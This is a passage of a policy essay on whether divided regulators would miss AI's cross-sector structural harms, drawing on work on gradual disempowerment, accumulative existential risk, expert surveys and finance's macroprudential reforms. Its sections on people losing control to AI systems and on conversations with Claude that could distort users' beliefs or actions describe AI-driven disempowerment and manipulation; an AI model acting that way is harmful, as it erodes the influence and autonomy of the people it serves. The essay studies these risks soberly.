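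None of these bodies has a duty to respond when the total amount of reporting falls. The CMA can see part of the cause in Google's data, and Ofcom can see changes in what people read. Ministers could subsidise local journalism or tax search companies to pay for it. But such a decision would draw on evidence about competition, plurality, copyright and elections, which no minister has to bring together.

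## Gaps, overlaps and effects that cross remits

A town can lose its only newspaper even if every regulator with an interest in the matter has done its job. Critics of dividing AI's harms among regulators often call this fragmentation, but the word covers at least five different problems, and solving one may do nothing about the others.

### Five problems under one name

A regulatory gap is a harm, such as the falling labour share, for which no existing body passes the coverage test. A regulatory overlap is a harm for which two or more bodies have duties or powers. An overlap can provide a backup, but it can also produce contradictory rules.

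Regulators' aims can conflict even when the law is clear about who does what. A competition authority that brings down the price of AI tools may leave a labour ministry with more young people who need help finding work, though neither body has made a mistake. Sharing information would not help much, because both could agree on the facts and still want different things. Someone with authority over both has to decide which aim matters more.

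A cumulative effect is a large effect made up of many changes, each too small to warrant action on its own. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI grew this way. But a cumulative effect can fall within one regulator's remit. Parliament could have dealt with this case by letting the CMA review any large increase in influence, without involving another regulator.

A cross-domain effect is a change in one field that causes a change in another. For example, when firms stop hiring juniors, the Treasury collects less national insurance. Similarly, AI answers in search may leave voters with less local reporting. These effects can be sudden and easy to see. If the bodies responsible for the two fields know about the connection, a regular exchange of figures may be enough.

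Cumulative and cross-domain effects are hardest to deal with when they occur together. Small changes in several fields then reinforce each other, and each regulator sees a modest change whose cause lies partly outside its remit. These cases are critics' best argument for making someone responsible for the whole. An ordinary gap is weaker evidence for this, because Parliament can usually fill it by extending an existing body's remit, as ministers proposed to do for chatbots under the Online Safety Act.

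### Overlaps and underlaps in law

The American law professor Jacob Gersen has written about "overlapping and underlapping" jurisdiction. Jurisdiction overlaps when Congress gives the same authority over a subject to several agencies instead of one. It underlaps when Congress, sometimes without meaning to, leaves part of the subject to no agency.

Gaps and overlaps can exist side by side. The FCC and the FEC both had a claim to regulate some television ads, but perhaps neither could regulate certain ads on streaming services.

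Overlaps also differ in how agencies share the power to act. *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen, 2014) discusses "either-or" enforcement, in which either of two agencies may act, and "Mother-may-I" schemes, in which one agency needs another's permission. Under an either-or scheme, one interested agency is enough to address a neglected harm, but if that agency needs permission from another that has no interest in the problem, the overlap may work much like a gap.

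Governments tend to hear about overlaps. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission litigating against each other over jurisdiction. In one such dispute, an appeals court ruled in 2013 that the energy regulator could not fine a trader $30 million for manipulating the price of natural gas futures, because only the futures regulator had authority over that market. Companies that have to satisfy two regulators also have good reason to complain, and enough money to do so effectively.

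Nobody brings a lawsuit over a gap between regulators' remits, because there is no agency to sue. A government that responds mainly to complaints will therefore spend more effort removing overlaps than finding gaps, and it may create new gaps when it removes overlaps.

### Why no body volunteers

A regulator could take on a neglected problem without waiting for instructions, at least where its remit is vague enough to allow it. In 2003 the law professor William Buzbee explained why regulators often don't. He used the term "regulatory commons" for a problem that many bodies could tackle but that belongs to none of them. The name comes from the common pasture, where each herder has reason to graze too many animals because the others share the damage. In a regulatory commons, each regulator instead has reason to do too little.

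Buzbee argues that such problems are unattractive to regulators. A regulator is unlikely to be blamed for doing nothing, since others could have acted too. If it does act, it cannot control the other regulators, whose decisions may make its rules ineffective, and it will find it harder to claim credit for any success. He adds that changing the status quo is especially unappealing when the harm affects many people slightly and responsibility for it is already divided.

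The junior posts fit this description well. Suppose Britain's Department for Work and Pensions paid firms £3,000 for each trainee they took on. The Treasury might then raise national insurance again, and competition might halve the price of the AI systems that do trainees' work. If junior posts kept disappearing, newspapers would report that the department had wasted public money, whereas few people would have blamed it for doing nothing.

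Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, reviews research on what agencies want and finds only mixed support for the common belief that they are empire builders who always want more power. An agency may prefer to keep firm control of what it already has and stay out of fields that are controversial or would bring it into conflict with other agencies. Gersen calls the result "under-reaching".

One of his examples is the Environmental Protection Agency, which insisted that it had no jurisdiction to regulate greenhouse gases. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did cover them. Another is the Food and Drug Administration, which for many years denied that it could regulate tobacco as a drug. After the agency reversed its position, the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it lacked the authority, and Congress had to pass a law in 2009 to grant it. An agency that says a problem lies outside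 its remit may therefore be avoiding trouble or may be right, and it can take years of litigation to find out which.

Some regulators volunteer to address a harm, as the FCC did when it proposed a rule on AI in political ads. But deceptive ads before a presidential election were a prominent problem, and the agency that dealt with them could expect some of the credit. Regulators have no similar incentive to take on a slow fall in labour's share of income.

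Buzbee's theory explains why regulators might ignore a real harm, but their inaction is not evidence that a harm is real. They may also leave a problem alone because it is small, the remedies are worse, or voters do not mind it. The theory is most useful once someone has shown by other means that the harm exists.

### When fields can be treated separately

Dividing government into ministries and agencies assumes that each can deal with its own field without worrying much about the rest. This is a good assumption when the system is what the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon called "nearly decomposable" in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). In such a system, the connections within each part are strong and those between the parts are weak but not zero.

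Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in each room soon reach nearly the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature a few minutes ahead can therefore ignore the other rooms, while predicting it a week ahead requires only the average temperature of each room.

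Over short periods, a regulator can do much of its work without considering other fields. This month's vacancies depend mostly on this month's labour market, and Ofcom can investigate a broadcaster without consulting the Treasury. But structural harms take years to develop, which gives weak connections between fields more time to matter. Simon's result is also encouraging for anyone who wants to oversee the whole, because they could perhaps rely on a few summary figures from each field and leave the detail to specialists.

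When a loss of human influence spreads from one area to another, the total loss can grow, because the first loss may not shrink as the second appears. For example, workers who lose bargaining power may then become less able to fund political campaigns, but losing political influence does not restore any of their bargaining power.

### An invented example with three fields

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose one index measures how much influence people have lost in each of three fields: the economy, the news and politics. A separate regulator oversees each field. Each year, people win back some influence, so 80% of each field's loss remains. Each field's loss also causes a new loss 15% as large in each of the other two the following year. The economy starts with a loss of 1, and no further losses come from outside the three fields.

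| Year | Economy | News | Politics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.77 |

The figures for the fields may not add up exactly to the total because of rounding. The total grows by 10% a year because each unit of loss becomes 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.10 units the next year. After four years the total is about 1.46, but the economy's own figure has fallen to about 0.61.

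The economic regulator could truthfully report an improvement four years in a row. Its figure starts rising again in the fifth year, as losses return from the other fields, but doesn't pass its starting level until the twelfth. By then the total loss has more than tripled. The other two regulators see their figures rise every year and might well respond sooner. But after four years each sees less than a third of the total loss, and neither would find the original cause by looking inside its own field.

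The same example also supports leaving the work to separate regulators. If each regulator cut the share of loss that carries over within its field from 80% to 65% a year, each unit of loss would lead to only 0.65 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.95 units the next year. The total would shrink by 5% a year, even though nobody was monitoring it and the fields still affected each other as much as before.

However, all three regulators would have to succeed. If only one made its cut, the total would still end up growing by about 6% a year, and if two did, by about 1%. This is a numerical example of Buzbee's problem. A regulator that did everything right could still fail because another had done nothing, and it might reasonably conclude that it should have spent its budget on something else.

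The result depends just as much on how strongly the fields affect each other. If each field keeps 80% of its loss, the total shrinks when less than 10% passes to each of the other two. At 8%, each unit leaves 0.80 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.96 units. In general, if each of *n* fields keeps a share *k* of its loss and passes a share *p* to each of the others, the total shrinks when *k* + (*n* − 1)*p* is less than 1. With five fields instead of three, the 10% threshold would fall to 5%, so many weak connections can do as much damage as a few strong ones.

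A loss in one sector can also produce a gain in another. Workers who lose their jobs may become more active in politics and vote for a party that promises to protect them. The example also assumes that the shares never change, but a public that notices a growing problem may fight harder to reverse it.

Those who trust separate regulators and those who want someone to oversee the whole disagree largely about facts. The answer depends on how fast each field recovers, how many fields affect each other, and how strongly. Neither side can look this up, because there is no agreed way to measure human influence in even one of these fields.

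### What American AI policy covers

It is easier to find out which harms a government has written about. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including laws, executive orders, agency documents and proposals that never became law. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated how thoroughly each document covered 24 risks. A passing mention of a few sentences at most counted as minimal coverage. Good coverage required an explicit description of measures against the risk, usually at least a paragraph long.

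| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security of AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Failure of governance to keep pace with AI | 267 | 107 |
| Deliberate disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Polluted information and loss of a shared reality | 41 | 12 |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Centralisation of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 |
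| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |

Almost half of the documents mention the security of AI systems, compared with about 5% for inequality and job quality and 3% for the centralisation of power. Similarly, in news and politics, three times as many documents mention deliberate disinformation, a form of misuse, as mention the gradual loss of a shared understanding of the facts.

Only 22% of the documents that mention system security cover it in detail. The share for inequality and job quality is almost as high, at 19%. American officials and legislators rarely write about AI's effect on jobs, but when they do, they are about as likely to propose something specific as when they write about security. Only one document out of 684 sets out detailed measures on the centralisation of power.

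Hung and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to agree on risks that raise questions about how to distribute money and power. They also observe that coverage tends to be thin where harms are complex, "indirect or cumulative", or where nobody is clearly responsible. Buzbee would predict roughly this pattern, and one would also expect it if officials thought that these harms were speculative or that AI policy was the wrong place to address them.

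That last possibility matters because the collection mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being about it. The Sherman Act limits monopolies whether or not they involve AI, and American tax law affects how a company compares the cost of a worker with the cost of software. As Hung and colleagues point out, a lack of coverage in the documents does not prove that there is a gap in regulation. Finance, one of the most heavily regulated industries in the country, had the largest mismatch they found between attention in the documents and experts' view of the danger.

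Their method has other limits. It counts a narrow bill the same as a major executive order and omits state laws such as California's. The researchers chose the AI model after comparing several models' judgements with human reviewers' on only six documents, so a difference of one or two documents in the smallest categories means little. But only a very large error would eliminate the gap between 332 and 21.

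However, general law covers only some of the harms that AI policy leaves out. Competition law does not cover political power, and layoff notice rules do not cover jobs that companies never create. In these cases, there does seem to be a regulatory gap, or at least a weak remit.

### What AI experts expect

Hung and colleagues used a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries to judge which industries were most vulnerable. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the survey in three rounds between September and November 2025 and reported it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey followed the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates and reasons, see a summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own. About four in five experts completed all three rounds. Each rated the likelihood and severity of only those risks on which they claimed expertise,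 so each estimate came from between 34 and 163 people.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a collapse of democracy around the world. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies added no new measures against AI's risks, and then assuming that they made practical and affordable efforts.

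The experts gave the centralisation of power an average 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm without new measures, and 11% with practical efforts. Inequality and unemployment also stood at 11% with such efforts, and only three other risks remained above 10%. The figure for competition between AI developers fell further, from about 17% to 7%. Some experts attributed the difference to the companies that build AI being well placed to capture its benefits and so become harder to challenge.

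The experts thought the general public was among the groups most vulnerable to AI's risks but had limited responsibility for dealing with them. They assigned most of that responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues argue that safety work on individual models cannot resolve risks like the centralisation of power, and that these risks are a matter for competition policy, labour protection and other areas of government.

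Supporters of existing regulators could welcome that conclusion, since competition authorities and labour ministries already exist. But the survey grouped governments, regulators and standards bodies together, so it provides no evidence on whether the experts would give the work to several regulators or to one. Saeri and colleagues see advantages in several layers of protection, but they also warn that when many share responsibility, nobody may take it. They add that competition may push developers to lobby for weaker regulation, in which case the two groups with most responsibility could fail at the same time.

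The percentages deserve less weight than the experts' reasons. The experts were specialists in AI's risks rather than proven forecasters, and some had put themselves forward for the survey. Earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The surveyed experts put all 24 risks at 5% or more even with practical efforts to reduce them, so it is hard to know how much an 11% rating means.

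The definition of a catastrophe is also a problem for structural harms. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of 1% of annual American output, so a slow fall in wages could exceed it without anyone noticing a disaster. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a catastrophic cyberattack than a gradual social change, which could make their estimates for structural harms too low. A five-year limit would also make estimates too low for any loss of influence that takes decades to build up.

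## Gradual disempowerment and whether divided regulators would miss it

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose power without any sudden disaster or plot by AI systems. AI would only have to keep improving while companies and governments replaced workers, advisers and officials with it because it was cheaper or better. They call the risk substantial but do not estimate its probability.

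### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system, such as an economy or a government, "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, whether or not that is fair or good. Their argument has six steps:

1. Today's large social systems are fairly well aligned, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned: people's deliberate choices, and the systems' need for human work and thought.
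3. If the systems come to need people less, people will have less influence over them, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make drift in the others worse.
6. If they all drift, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

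The first two claims describe the present, and few people would dispute them in outline. The conclusion depends most on the third claim, and therefore on how much of people's influence comes from being needed. It also requires AI to eventually become better than people at almost all the work that institutions rely on. If AI could do only half of that work, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

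### Influence that comes from being needed

People have explicit control over institutions when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also have implicit control because institutions cannot function without them. A café sells coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and its customers can afford the coffee because they work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and labour's share of income there has stayed at around 60% for more than a century.

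Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged states to provide education and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs a loyal police force and army, and officers may refuse to fire on their neighbours. Ideas also depend on people to spread, so an ideology that ruins its followers' lives tends to run out of followers. AI might take over all these roles, including policing and spreading ideas.

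Much explicit control depends on implicit control. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the customers have money to withhold. But an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's, so people might keep control of the state, and use it to control everything else, even if nobody needed their work.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because a government that no longer needs its citizens loses less by ignoring them. They point to rentier states, which rely on oil or similar income rather than taxes and tend to be less answerable to the public. This comparison is easy to overstate, as when *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia. Norway has remained a democracy with a large oil income, but its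 example is only partly reassuring because it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens' wages.

The loss of influence could take a mild or an extreme form. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, thanks to shares, benefits or a basic income, but the economy and government increasingly run without them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions now reach a wide audience although they have little influence in the states where they live. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford food or energy because AI systems can use the land and energy more profitably. Regulators would find relative disempowerment much harder to notice, because most of the figures they usually track could be improving.

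*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. Dependence alone is not enough, since people depend on electricity without taking orders from power companies.

### Why one field may fail to correct another

Governments regulate markets, newspapers criticise governments and customers can punish companies, so one field might correct a problem in another. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why this may not happen.

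The connections between fields can carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. For example, tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway politicians and public attitudes. But many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising, so the example is better evidence that correction can be slow than that it fails.

A remedy can also move the problem to a different field. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would have money, but they would depend on the state for it, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI by deciding what they could read would gain power over what they believed.

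The last reason is that similar incentives operate in every field. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to a faster competitor, and an army that does so may lose a war. Employment law and payroll taxes can add to the pressure by raising the cost of hiring people but not of using AI. A labour ministry that improves workers' conditions may therefore also make AI more attractive to employers. If people are losing influence in every field at once, they are poorly placed to use their influence in one field to regain it in another.

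### A slow build-up that ends in collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes harms that accumulate across fields, but hers end in collapse. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a single superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event brings it down. In her main example, set in 2040, manipulation, surveillance, cybercrime and mass unemployment have already weakened society when a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Market crashes, riots and wars follow.

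Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could unfold without a blackout or a crash. That makes it harder to detect, since regulators usually learn that they have missed a problem when something goes wrong.

Kasirzadeh worries about a "risk fragmentation problem", in which experts on AI's ethical harms and experts on catastrophes use separate concepts and leave blind spots between them. For accumulating harms, she recommends a network of bodies rather than a single one. Each would monitor one sector and share data about emerging patterns, while oversight of advanced AI development would be centralised. Someone can therefore take slow, cross-domain harm very seriously and still want sectoral bodies to do most of the monitoring.

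### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both treat the public as onlookers, and that their scenarios include feedback that worsens the harm but none that reduces it. History suggests that people resist. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to go in different directions, which would make a single worldwide outcome less likely.

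He is right that this is a serious omission, because enough resistance would make the total loss in the earlier three-field example shrink.

But Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and Hollywood's writers had leverage because studios still needed scripts. Withholding work is effective only while somebody still needs it. As for revolt, Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance might let a government stop unrest before it became a threat. Much therefore depends on whether people notice the trend while they can still do something about it. The alternative Jedlička imagines, organised conflict between people who live off the AI industry and people it has displaced, is not especially comforting either.

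### What economists assume

Kulveit disagrees with economists mostly about their assumptions. In a February 2026 essay, *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, he argues that most economists who write about a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI) keep assumptions that make sense only in a human economy. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. He gives work by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and by Philip Trammell as examples.

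Some economists expect people to keep their economic role because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system drafts contracts 100 times as fast as a person and proofreads twice as fast. If the system's time is scarce, its owner should use it for contracts and pay people to proofread.

Kulveit replies that the system's time may not be scarce, because the owner can start another copy. If a copy costs 50p an hour to run and proofreads twice as fast as a person, an hour of the person's work is worth 25p to the owner. People still have a comparative advantage in proofreading, but they cannot live on 25p an hour.

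He also objects that economists usually take property rights for granted. A family could live on its shares in AI companies, but its ownership may be only a line in a database, and somebody has to be willing to enforce it. Whether people will keep enforcing it depends on politics as much as economics.

Kulveit warns that an analysis with ten crucial assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, holds in only 0.6% of cases. His own thesis, which rests on six claims, is open to the same kind of criticism. If each claim had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. The claims are not independent, and the first two are probably more than 80% likely. Still, a reader can find every claim plausible and reasonably doubt the conclusion.

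An economist who commented on *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* broadly agreed with Kulveit, and complained that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions and journal editors prefer to play it safe. This is only one person's experience, but if it is typical, economics journals may be a poor guide to what economists think about a post-AGI future.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, suggest why people might remain necessary. In their model, the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of checking it, so people's ability to verify AI's work becomes the main limit on growth. Experienced lawyers who can spot a bad contract might then have plenty of bargaining power. But the model also implies a growing gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check, and firms that stop training juniors will widen it.

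### The added argument about regulators

Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss how governments should divide work among regulators. The conclusion that divided regulators would miss gradual disempowerment depends on their thesis and on additional claims they do not make.

*Gradual Disempowerment* supports two premises of the argument that divided regulators would miss people's loss of influence: part of the loss lies in the links between fields, and a remedy in one field can move the problem to another. The argument also assumes that each regulator measures only its own field and that nobody else is responsible for watching the whole. If all four premises are true, every regulator could do its job well while people's influence declined and nobody responded.

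Regulators' remits mostly support the claim about measurement. A regulator can read another's reports but has little reason to act on them if the problem lies outside its remit. The claim that nobody else has the task is much more doubtful.

### A country where every regulator succeeds

Imagine a country that seems to manage the arrival of AI extremely well over 20 years. The figures are invented and allow for inflation.

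| | At the start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average household income | £50,000 | £60,000 |
| – from work | £40,000 | £12,000 |
| – from state benefits | £6,000 | £42,000 |
| – from savings and other sources | £4,000 | £6,000 |
| Share of tax revenue from taxes on wages | 60% | 10% |
| Share of tax revenue from AI companies | 5% | 70% |

Four public bodies each report accurately on their own sector. The labour ministry reports that benefits have more than replaced lost wages and that poverty has fallen. The competition authority finds that six AI companies compete hard on price and none has more than a quarter of the market. The media regulator counts a dozen independent news organisations and finds that chatbots answer questions accurately. The electoral regulator records high turnout, an honest count and no secret donations.

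Yet the dependence between the state and its citizens has reversed. At the start, a long general strike would have put 60% of the government's revenue at risk, and the average household received 12% of its income from the state. Twenty years later, a strike would threaten only 10% of revenue, and the average household receives 70% of its income from the state.

The AI companies have gained the leverage that workers lost. Suppose the finance minister proposes a higher tax on them, and each company separately hints that it may move its data centres abroad. She will have to take this seriously, even if the companies have not colluded or broken any other rule. If she cuts benefits instead, the citizens who object can do little damage to her budget.

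They can still vote her out, and that may be protection enough. Pensioners in many countries live largely on state payments, and politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas the imagined government no longer relies much on anyone's work. No modern democracy has been in that position, so nobody can be confident that votes alone would be enough.

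The country could instead have given every household shares in the AI companies, so that people did not have to rely on a yearly decision about benefits. Ownership is not a complete answer either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. *Token Taxes* sensibly argues that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

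The example shows only that citizens could lose leverage even if every regulator succeeded by its own measure. It does not show that this outcome is likely, and a country that could replace every lost wage might also be good at protecting its democracy.

### Who already looks across fields

In the imagined country, the finance ministry would be the first to know about the change in tax revenue, because it collects the money or depends on those who do. A real government has several bodies whose work spans many sectors. Britain's Treasury deals with every department's spending, and the Office for Budget Responsibility forecasts revenue from each major tax. The Office for National Statistics publishes figures on pay, profits and benefits. The cabinet can discuss any subject, and parliamentary committees can summon ministers from several departments.

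Governments therefore have the information to watch for harms across sectors, but perhaps nobody in them has the job of doing so. A finance ministry's main concerns are paying for public services and controlling borrowing, so it might welcome a switch from taxing wages to taxing very profitable companies. Statisticians would publish the figures, but nobody would normally expect them to judge what the figures meant for citizens' influence. Ministers and members of parliament could consider this, but they have no particular duty to. Narayan had seen no single study of the gaps in AI regulation, which suggests that a government may not look across fields even when it can.

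What the government lacks, then, is a duty to consider the figures together, which is a much smaller problem than the original argument implied.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that a government might not use the information it has because urgent and emotional issues crowd out slow ones. Each crisis also takes money and analysts away from long-term work, until few people remain who know how to do it. In Sahoo's simulation, the decline in people's ability to challenge AI's decisions becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if the government adopts common safeguards. These figures deserve little weight because they come from his own model and not from observation of real governments. The mechanism is plausible, though, and could affect a new central body as much as an old ministry.

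### Seeing the trend and changing it

A government that noticed the trend in time would still have to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI's revenues and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. But limits on AI usually sacrifice some of its benefits, and the more valuable those benefits are, the harder companies will try to get around the limits. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

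Competition between countries makes this harder. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One restricts AI and grows 2% a year, while the other does not and grows 4%. After 20 years, the cautious country's economy is about a third smaller than the other's. It may have protected its citizens' influence at home but lost much of its own influence abroad, which no domestic regulator can prevent, however wide its remit.

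The disempowerment thesis also implies a risk in giving the government more power. If one office controlled benefits, taxes on AI companies, media rules and election law, a leader who wanted to ignore the public would need to capture only that office. Sahoo would strengthen some of the barriers between fields by limiting companies' political speech, restricting flows of money and keeping cultural institutions independent. Someone who fully accepts the thesis could therefore have good reason to want regulators to remain divided.

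Regulators could, however, share information without merging their powers. A body could gather and publish figures from every field without controlling benefits, broadcasters or elections, though it would need to know what to measure.

### The proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate indicators for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track the labour share and an "AI share", which counts AI separately from labour and capital. They would also measure how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without supervision. All of these except the labour share would require companies to disclose much more than they do now.

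For culture, the proposed indicators include the proportion of popular content made by people rather than AI systems, and the number and depth of people's relationships with AI. For politics, they include AI's role in the courts, policymaking and the security services, and how effectively elections and other democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand the law. This measure would be noisy, because laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

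They would also monitor the links between fields, for instance by recording how much AI contributes to lobbying. Existing regulators are less likely to do this by themselves than any other part of the proposal. A labour ministry has an obvious reason to calculate the labour share, but a less obvious one to check whether companies that save on wages spend more on politics.

None of these indicators has an agreed danger level. Kulveit and colleagues list where tipping points lie as an open research question, along with how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but the scale is shorthand and nobody has used it to measure a country. It also does not specify how influence is distributed, so a society in which 100 people made every important decision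 might score quite well.

### Measuring effects on individual users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower risk. It used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that went against their values. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

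Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more frequent when people discussed relationships or their way of life. Some users had Claude write whole series of romantic messages, with instructions on when to send each one. A few later regretted sending them, and one wrote "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for harm, because they could not see what people did after the conversation ended. They also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations on which users gave feedback. They do not know why, and a change in who gave feedback could be part of the explanation. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models on short-term approval could make the problem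 worse.

Everyone in the imagined country could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values but have no influence over the economy or the state. Conversely, a chatbot could persuade someone of a conspiracy theory in a society where citizens remained in control. Sharma and colleagues recognise the difference and describe the disempowerment in Kulveit's scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the kind they studied.

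They do suggest how one could lead to the other. Teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people who work alone. If the assistants subtly shift these teams' judgements, a growing amount of important work could reflect values the people involved do not hold. A study of conversations cannot show whether this is happening across an economy. Researchers would need other evidence, such as who makes the main decisions in large companies, how much government revenue comes from wages, and how often policy changes when public opinion does.

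## How finance added oversight of the whole system

Before 2008, financial regulators mostly checked each bank separately. The crisis that year showed that this approach missed some harms, because banks can bring each other down even when each acts sensibly. Governments responded with macroprudential oversight, which means supervising risks to the financial system as a whole.

### Why careful banks can fail together

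Suppose a bank owns loans and bonds worth 100. It has borrowed 95 from depositors and other lenders, and the remaining 5 is its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Its supervisor wants capital to be at least 5% of assets. The bank loses 1 on bad loans, so its ratio falls to about 4%. Investors may not want to put money into a bank that has just made a loss, so it gets back to 5% by selling assets worth 19 and repaying lenders with the cash.

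| | Assets | Capital | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100.0 | 5.0 | 5.0% |
| After losing 1 | 99.0 | 4.0 | 4.0% |
| After selling 19 | 80.0 | 4.0 | 5.0% |
| After prices fall by 1% | 79.2 | 3.2 | 4.0% |

If only one bank did this, prices would barely move and its supervisor would be satisfied. But if every bank has made a similar loss, they all sell at once. Even if each bank gets the old price for what it sells, a further 1% fall in prices costs it 0.8 on the 80 it still owns, which brings its ratio back down to about 4%. It must then sell another 15.2. If each round of sales lowers prices by 1%, three rounds destroy about half the capital the bank had left after its original loss, although prices have fallen by only about 3%.

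Like the law firm that stops hiring trainees, a bank that refused to sell would change very little by itself. An authority responsible for the whole system could lower the required ratio to 4% just after the banks have lost money, so that none of them would have to sell. This would look reckless to the supervisor of a single bank. Lowering the ratio is much safer if the authority has already made the banks build up extra capital in good years, so most macroprudential policy consists of preparing for future shocks.

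### Britain's three authorities before the crisis

From the late 1990s, Britain divided responsibility for finance among three bodies. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual firms. The Bank of England looked after the stability of the whole system, and the Treasury was responsible for the law and for any use of public money.

Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, concluded in *The Turner Review* (2009) that the FSA had concentrated too much on individual firms and too little on risks across the system. The Bank of England had analysed those risks well, but its analysis had not led to action. Turner quoted Paul Tucker, a senior Bank official, who called the problem "underlap" rather than overlap. In 2010 the Treasury said no single institution had held the responsibility, authority and powers to monitor the whole system and respond to dangerous trends.

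Under the coverage test, the Bank had information and the FSA had powers over each firm, but neither had both. Critics fear this kind of gap in AI regulation, and in finance it occurred and was very expensive.

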